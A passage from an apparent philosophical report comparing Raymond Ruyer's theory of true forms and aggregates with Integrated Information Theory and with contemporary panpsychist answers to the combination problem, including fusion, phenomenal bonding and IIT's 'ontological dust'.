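### How IIT has fared

Some evidence from people does fit the theory. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it report no loss of consciousness. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently. Researchers have also found that when they send magnetic pulses into the cortex, the electrical response is less complex in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. But neither finding involves calculating Φ, which nobody can do exactly for more than a few units, and a rival theory that stressed feedback could explain both.

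IIT has also been tested against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance and let others test them, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Some predictions of each theory succeeded, but the sustained synchronisation that IIT predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear. Hoel thinks the exercise settled nothing.

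The encyclopedia article *Integrated information theory* reports that a number of scholars called IIT unfalsifiable pseudoscience in 2023, and that a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* repeated the charge in 2025. It also mentions a survey in which only a small minority of researchers fully endorsed the theory. The failed prediction suggests that IIT is at least partly falsifiable, but supporters could drop the claim about synchronisation and keep the five requirements, so the core of IIT is harder to test than its predictions about the brain.

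### Ruyer and IIT compared

No published work in English seems to compare Ruyer with IIT directly. Segall comes closest, in Part VIII of his 2026 monograph, but he compares IIT with Alfred North Whitehead, the British philosopher who took momentary experiences to be the basic units of nature. Segall finds IIT's notion of intrinsicality similar to Whitehead's idea that each such experience exists for itself. He suspects that IIT isolates a conscious system too much from its surroundings, since for Whitehead a subject arises by taking in the world that preceded it. He is also wary of quantifying felt unity.

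Segall nevertheless considers IIT's implications for language models noteworthy. He writes that IIT, if true, rules out computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness on any hardware. He draws no metaphysical conclusion from the mathematics, and he thinks it premature to dismiss the theory as pseudoscience.

Segall brings up Ruyer later in the same chapter, when he objects to an article by Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup. He says they look for consciousness among the things surveyed, when consciousness is what does the surveying. He does not direct this objection at IIT, but it would seem to apply, because an outside experimenter could in principle compile the whole table of probabilities from which φ is calculated. Segall does not make the comparisons that follow, which set Ruyer's claims beside those of Tononi and his colleagues.

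Ruyer, Tononi and Boly all hold that a real individual is one thing for itself. Tononi and Boly use "absolute" much as Ruyer does in "absolute survey". They say a conscious being exists absolutely, while a table or a planet exists only relative to someone. They also agree with Ruyer that sand dunes and crowds are aggregates, and that today's computers are many small entities that do not form a larger one.

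But Ruyer and IIT differ on what holds a thing together. The two copying units have only external linkages, so Ruyer would call the pair an aggregate. Under IIT the pair is a complex, because each unit influences the other. Ruyer left open which bonds a brain has and a computer lacks. On IIT's account they are dense two-way connections, but Ruyer could not accept this answer without giving up his distinction between internal bonds and external linkages.

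IIT also offers the independent test that Ruyer never found. Tononi agrees with him that experience is private but thinks that an outside observer can calculate its structure. For lichen, this would mean calculating φ for the alga, for the fungus and for the two together, which nobody can yet do in practice. The test would also not provide the intermediate category that lichen seemed to need, because exclusion means that an element is either in a complex or outside it.

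Ruyer and Tononi disagree most sharply about the living body. Ruyer counted his unconscious man as one thing, but Tononi and Boly conclude that a man in dreamless sleep is not. His organs work, but he exists as one individual only for the friend who sees him. In himself he has disintegrated into what they call "ontological dust", a multitude of minute complexes. Even when he wakes, the conscious complex probably occupies only part of his cortex, and his body as a whole is still not an individual in its own right. On this view, an elephant, which Ruyer ranked with the atom, would be a large aggregate containing a small region of conscious brain.

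Complexes cannot overlap either, so the neurons in a conscious complex have no existence of their own while it lasts. Tononi and Boly write that "if you and I exist, our neurons don't also exist." Ruyer's organism, however, possesses its cells, which are true forms inside a larger true form. Ruyer therefore needs to explain how one individual can contain others, while Tononi has to accept that a neuron stops being an individual when it becomes connected enough with its neighbours.

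A true form also has to keep acting, whereas in IIT a complex's experience depends on what its units *could* do to one another. IIT therefore implies that a nearly silent cortex can be conscious, provided its neurons can still fire. Tononi and Boly also reject anything like Ruyer's themes. They agree with him that a signal has no meaning without a conscious being to understand it, but they locate meanings inside individual minds, not in a realm beyond space.

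Tononi's theory allows conscious machines, and Tononi and Koch grant a trace of experience even to a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory. Ruyer ruled out conscious machines, but his position is closer to Tononi's if he never gave up the view that a perfect copy of a dog would be conscious. The copy would also be conscious under Tononi's theory, since it would have all the dog's causal connections. But the theory does not require flesh, so silicon units that affected one another with the same probabilities as the dog's neurons would have the same Φ.

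## Panpsychism and the problem of combining minds

Ruyer's elephant has an inner side, and so do its cells and their molecules. He therefore has to explain how one animal can contain so many subjects. Panpsychists have much the same problem, and since the 1990s they have worked out a range of answers that we can judge Ruyer's against.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the panpsychists whom philosophers now take seriously use "mind" to mean experience, not thought. On their view, there is something it is like to be an electron, but it has no hopes or opinions. Most panpsychists also agree with Ruyer that tables and rocks have no minds of their own, though they think a rock's fundamental parts have experience.

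One argument for panpsychism is that experience could not arise from matter that had none. Galen Strawson contrasts experience with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but we can understand why water flows once we know that its molecules slide past one another. Strawson argues that we have no similar way to understand how particles without feeling could produce pain, so the particles must already have had some feeling. Conrad found much the same view in Ruyer.

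Another argument for panpsychism starts from the fact that physicists describe how an electron behaves, but not what it is in itself. People know one kind of matter from the inside, their own brains, and it involves experience. Philip Goff argues that the simplest guess is that other matter involves experience too.

Ruyer reasoned along these lines in the 1930s. Vaillant (2021), in *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, explains that Ruyer "turned materialism around" by treating the brain as what a mind looks like to an observer. At first he applied this to every physical structure, so that even a stick or a brick had some ill-defined subjectivity. Later he conceded that some structures have none and distinguished true forms from aggregates, so the distinction was partly a correction to his own panpsychism.

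### Where large minds come from

Panpsychists disagree about how a person's mind is related to smaller minds. Constitutive micropsychists hold that it consists in them. The encyclopedia compares this with a party at Bill's house. If Bill and his friends are dancing and drinking there, nothing more is needed for there to be a party. Likewise, a person's consciousness would be a great many particles, each with its own faint experience, interacting in a certain way.

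Emergentists hold that the small minds cause a new one, which is as fundamental as they are. Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup think the small minds continue to exist alongside it. William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch think the small minds fuse. In Seager's version, they cease to exist and the conscious brain has no parts. Mørch thinks the parts remain, but that they depend on the whole after the fusion, whereas the whole depended on them before.

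Cosmopsychists usually hold that the universe is the one fundamental conscious thing and that human minds derive from it. On this view, the universe need not be a god or even able to think, since its experience might be too disordered to support thought.

### A hundred feelings

The American psychologist and philosopher William James raised the difficulty in 1890. He wrote that each of a hundred feelings remains "shut in its own skin", however closely you pack them together. If a feeling of the whole arose, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the others. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word from a twelve-word sentence. Nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence, however hard each man thought of his word.

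Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, turns James's point into an argument against constitutive panpsychism. It helps to spell out the assumptions, using "subject" for anything that has experiences:

1. A conscious brain contains many small subjects.
2. The person is a further subject, distinct from each of them.
3. The person's existence consists entirely in the existence and arrangement of the small subjects.
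4. If so, those subjects could not exist in that arrangement without the person.
5. Any group of subjects, however arranged, could exist without a further subject.

These claims cannot all be true. Most of the dispute concerns the last one. Its defenders ask us to imagine a creature physically identical to a human, in which every particle has experience but the creature as a whole has none. The description doesn't seem contradictory, so they infer that such a creature is possible.

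Panpsychists cannot easily dismiss this reasoning, because many of them rejected materialism for a similar reason: they could imagine a human body with no experience. They could reply that nobody knows what an electron's experience would be like, so our failure to see how such experiences make up a person proves little. But a materialist could defend materialism in the same way, by pointing to our ignorance of neurons.

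### Which claim to give up

Constitutive micropsychists have to deny that the small subjects could exist in the same arrangement without the person. Goff suggests that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, joins them into a larger subject. The obvious candidate is the relation between two experiences that somebody has together, such as seeing a dog and hearing it bark. Chalmers asks how far such bonds would extend. If A is bonded to C whenever A is bonded to B and B to C, the whole universe may be a single subject. If not, there will be a vast number of tiny overlapping subjects and probably no people. He still considers bonding one of the more promising replies, whereas *Against Phenomenal Bonding* argues that it does not answer the argument about summing subjects.

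Roelofs argues in *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* that if people are conscious because their parts are, then so are tables, the solar system and all the air in a room. Most panpsychists try to avoid this conclusion, but Roelofs accepts it. Arrangements of matter vary continuously from a brain to a table leg, and Roelofs sees no principled place to draw a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious ones. Roelofs also rejects a blurred line, on the grounds that fundamental properties don't have blurred boundaries. The table's consciousness would be nothing over and above that of its parts, and it would involve no attention, memory or reflection.

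Emergentists who still believe in the small minds deny that these make up the person. They think James's hundred-and-first feeling is a new fact, produced by a law of nature. But it is hard to say what the new mind does. If physical causes already account for everything the particles do, the mind has no effect on them. If it does move them, biologists should be able to detect the difference, and David Papineau argues that they have found no sign of one.

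Seager's fusion removes the small subjects from the conscious brain, so none remain to be combined. Chalmers objects that the large mind is then not made of small ones and must be a new fundamental thing. The only possible physical basis he knows of is entanglement, in which physicists assign a state to the whole system of particles and not to each particle separately. But there seems to be no stable entanglement on the scale of a brain.

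Cosmopsychists deny that the person derives from small subjects, but they have to explain how one universal subject gives rise to many limited ones. Chalmers thinks this is just as hard as explaining how small subjects combine into a person.

A panpsychist could also deny that the person is a further subject. In a modern version of Leibniz's view, I might be a single quark in my brain. Chalmers asks what would happen to me when that quark disappeared, and why the other quarks, which are physically just like it, would not have my experiences too.

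### Ruyer's absorbed atoms

James applied his argument to matter as well as to minds. He wrote that water is only the old atoms in a new position, and that a sum exists only for a bystander who takes it as one. Ruyer says nearly the same thing about clouds and crowds, and he could have agreed with James about the twelve men. He disagrees about the water molecule because he thinks its atoms do not stay closed off from one another.

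In a passage that fipipefpipe reprints, Ruyer says that interacting particles become a single domain in which the elementary unities are "nearly absorbed". David Duffy, who discussed Ruyer with Roelofs in the comments on the post, quotes Ruyer as saying that activity can pass from the elements to the system as their binding strengthens. When the system loses its unity, the elements "reassume their own activity and their freedom".

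This resembles fusion much more than a party. Chalmers does not discuss Ruyer, but his objection applies to Ruyer's view too. If the atoms' minds still exist in the molecule, Ruyer has to explain how they combine to form another mind. If they are gone, the molecule's mind is not made of them, and he has to explain where it comes from. "Nearly absorbed" falls between these possibilities, and it isn't clear what a nearly absent subject would be, since a subject that is only nearly absent is still present.

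Ruyer would not have wanted to call the molecule's mind emergent. He opposed the picture of nature as a building whose higher floors emerge from a ground floor of matter. Smith quotes him as saying that the emergence of life as something absolutely new "is no longer a philosophical problem", since a molecule and a bacillus are both true forms. That removes the jump from mindless matter to minds, but James worried about the jump from many minds to one. "Absorption" is mostly a new name for that problem. The physics of the molecule shows that the electrons lose their separateness, but it doesn't show that any experiences merge.

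Animals present a different difficulty, because they usually develop from an egg that divides, not from cells coming together. Ruyer says that a dividing cell gradually gives up its own unity in favour of its parts, so he faces a small version of the cosmopsychists' problem of how one subject can give rise to many. (The comparison is this report's, not Ruyer's or his commentators'.) Division also cannot fully explain how an animal forms. An elephant grows by taking in food and water, and on Ruyer's account every water molecule was a subject before the elephant drank it.

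Ruyer also cannot say exactly when fusion happens. In a molecule it happens when the electrons' wave functions overlap, but the overlap increases smoothly as atoms approach each other, so there is no moment at which several subjects become one. For larger beings he describes colonisation, division and hierarchical association, but these are ways of growing and don't determine which associations have a mind of their own. Duffy, who is sympathetic to him, concedes that Ruyer did not know what kinds of bonds produce a unified consciousness.

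Roelofs doubts that step-by-step interaction marks any fundamental difference between a machine and an organism, and points out that the forces in a rock or a raindrop also preserve its shape through many disturbances. Ruyer could answer that a raindrop has no aim that it could fail to achieve. But Roelofs thinks flexibility in pursuing goals is also a matter of degree, and Ruyer's own account of binding makes individuality a matter of degree. Ruyer therefore needs to explain why a raindrop would have no individuality at all.

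Chalmers adds that even a successful account of how subjects combine would have to explain the qualities and structure of human experience. The question about structure is awkward for Ruyer, who holds that the table we see is an area of visual cortex as it exists in itself. Each half of the visual field corresponds to cortex in the opposite hemisphere, and the centre takes up far more tissue than the edges. Yet the table looks like one undistorted surface. Michael Lockwood suggests that such mismatches arise from picturing the brain in terms of classical physics, a reply that would have suited Ruyer. But Chalmers thinks the brain's quantum state is also structured quite differently from experience.

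### Monads, occasions and the word "panpsychist"

Leibniz had already combined a mental view of nature with a distinction between real unities and heaps. He held that the basic things are monads, simple mind-like substances that cannot act on one another. Gilles Deleuze called Ruyer the latest of Leibniz's great disciples, although *A Deleuzian Dialogue between Leibniz and Ruyer* (2024) notes that Ruyer often criticised Leibniz and stressed their differences. One difference that matters for the problem of combining minds is that monads never merge, whereas Ruyer's atoms bond and lose some of their separateness.

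Whitehead called the momentary experiences in his theory "occasions". He thought their activities thwart one another and average out in lifeless matter but are coordinated in a living body. This is close to Ruyer's contrast between a crowd and an organism. Segall's *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* equates true forms with Whitehead's occasions, and aggregates with what Whitehead called "societies". The match is poor for an elephant, which Ruyer counts as one lasting true form, because Whitehead's occasions perish almost at once and he counted living bodies as societies.

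According to Seager's *Whitehead and the Revival (?) of Panpsychism*, Whitehead apparently never called himself a panpsychist, and he denied that consciousness accompanies every feeling. Seager thinks this is largely a matter of terminology, because Whitehead used "consciousness" to mean something more reflective than bare feeling.

In 1959 Ruyer wrote that he wanted to give a precise meaning to "vitalisme panpsychique" (panpsychic vitalism), and Vaillant calls him a panpsychist without reservation. Smith thinks the label misses what is new in Ruyer, who was looking for the schema common to matter, life and mind. Saying that everything is consciousness, or that everything is life, only picks one level of that old hierarchy. fipipefpipe adds that panpsychists model everything on the human psyche, while Ruyer models it on the organism. That criticism doesn't apply to present-day panpsychists,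 who don't credit electrons with anything like a human psyche.

If, on Ruyer's account, there is something it is like to be a water molecule, he is a panpsychist in the current sense, whatever his reasons. If there isn't, he is closer to panprotopsychism, the view that basic things have properties that are not experiences but can together produce them. He would then have to explain how feeling arises from self-presence without feeling, and the visual field would be weak evidence for such self-presence because it is itself an experience. Vaillant's reading avoids this difficulty by taking the subjectivity of Ruyer's 1937 book to be what philosophers now call qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

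### Ontological dust

Tononi did not build IIT on panpsychism, but critics often object that it leads to it. The review article *Panpsychism and dualism in the science of consciousness* (2024) treats IIT as the prime example of a theory committed to both panpsychism and dualism. In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues accept that IIT implies a kind of panpsychism, which they argue is distinctive and harmless.

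They apply the exclusion requirement to arbitrary patches of matter and infer that conscious patches tile space and time without gaps, and that every bit of matter belongs to exactly one patch at any moment. Nearly all the patches are "ontological dust", the tiny complexes that Tononi and Boly's dreamless sleeper broke up into. Only very complex arrangements of matter have experiences with much content.

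Most panpsychists who start from small minds assign them to fundamental particles and then have to explain how they relate to a person's mind. Under IIT, a conscious region of cortex contains no smaller subjects, so James's hundred feelings never exist at the same time as the hundred-and-first. IIT resembles fusion in this respect, and Mørch has developed a version of fusion from it. Chalmers suggests that an earlier version of IIT could count as emergent panpsychism, with Tononi's principle as the law by which the larger mind arises.

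IIT also supplies the sharp borders that Ruyer lacks, but it implies that a cluster of neurons which would be conscious by itself loses its separate consciousness when it becomes part of a larger complex, even if nothing inside the cluster has changed. Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that consciousness should depend on a system's surroundings. Barrett and colleagues answer that an experience can exist "for itself", independently of any observer, and still depend on neighbouring matter. This removes the contradiction, but the dependence on surroundings is still strange.

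Ruyer's self-forming atoms are much more stable individuals than the minute subjects that make up IIT's "dust". Smith reports Ruyer's remark that an atom disintegrates far more violently than a human being because its binding energy is extraordinary. A grain of IIT's dust has almost no unity, its borders need not match an atom's, and they shift as matter moves. A brick would be an aggregate on both views, but for Ruyer its atoms are lasting individuals, whereas under IIT it might consist of different minute subjects from one moment to the next.

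Nobody has calculated the φ of an atom, or of any other real physical system. Barrett and colleagues point out that the formula works only if a system's present state determines the probabilities of its next state, and that brains, as scientists usually model them, don't meet this condition. The formula also requires separate units, while the best theories in physics describe continuous fields. The tiling is therefore a deduction from IIT's rules, and it might not follow from a future version of the theory.

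Barrett and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike the word "panpsychism" could call the dust "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for richer experiences. But if a grain of dust feels anything at all, the theory is still panpsychist.
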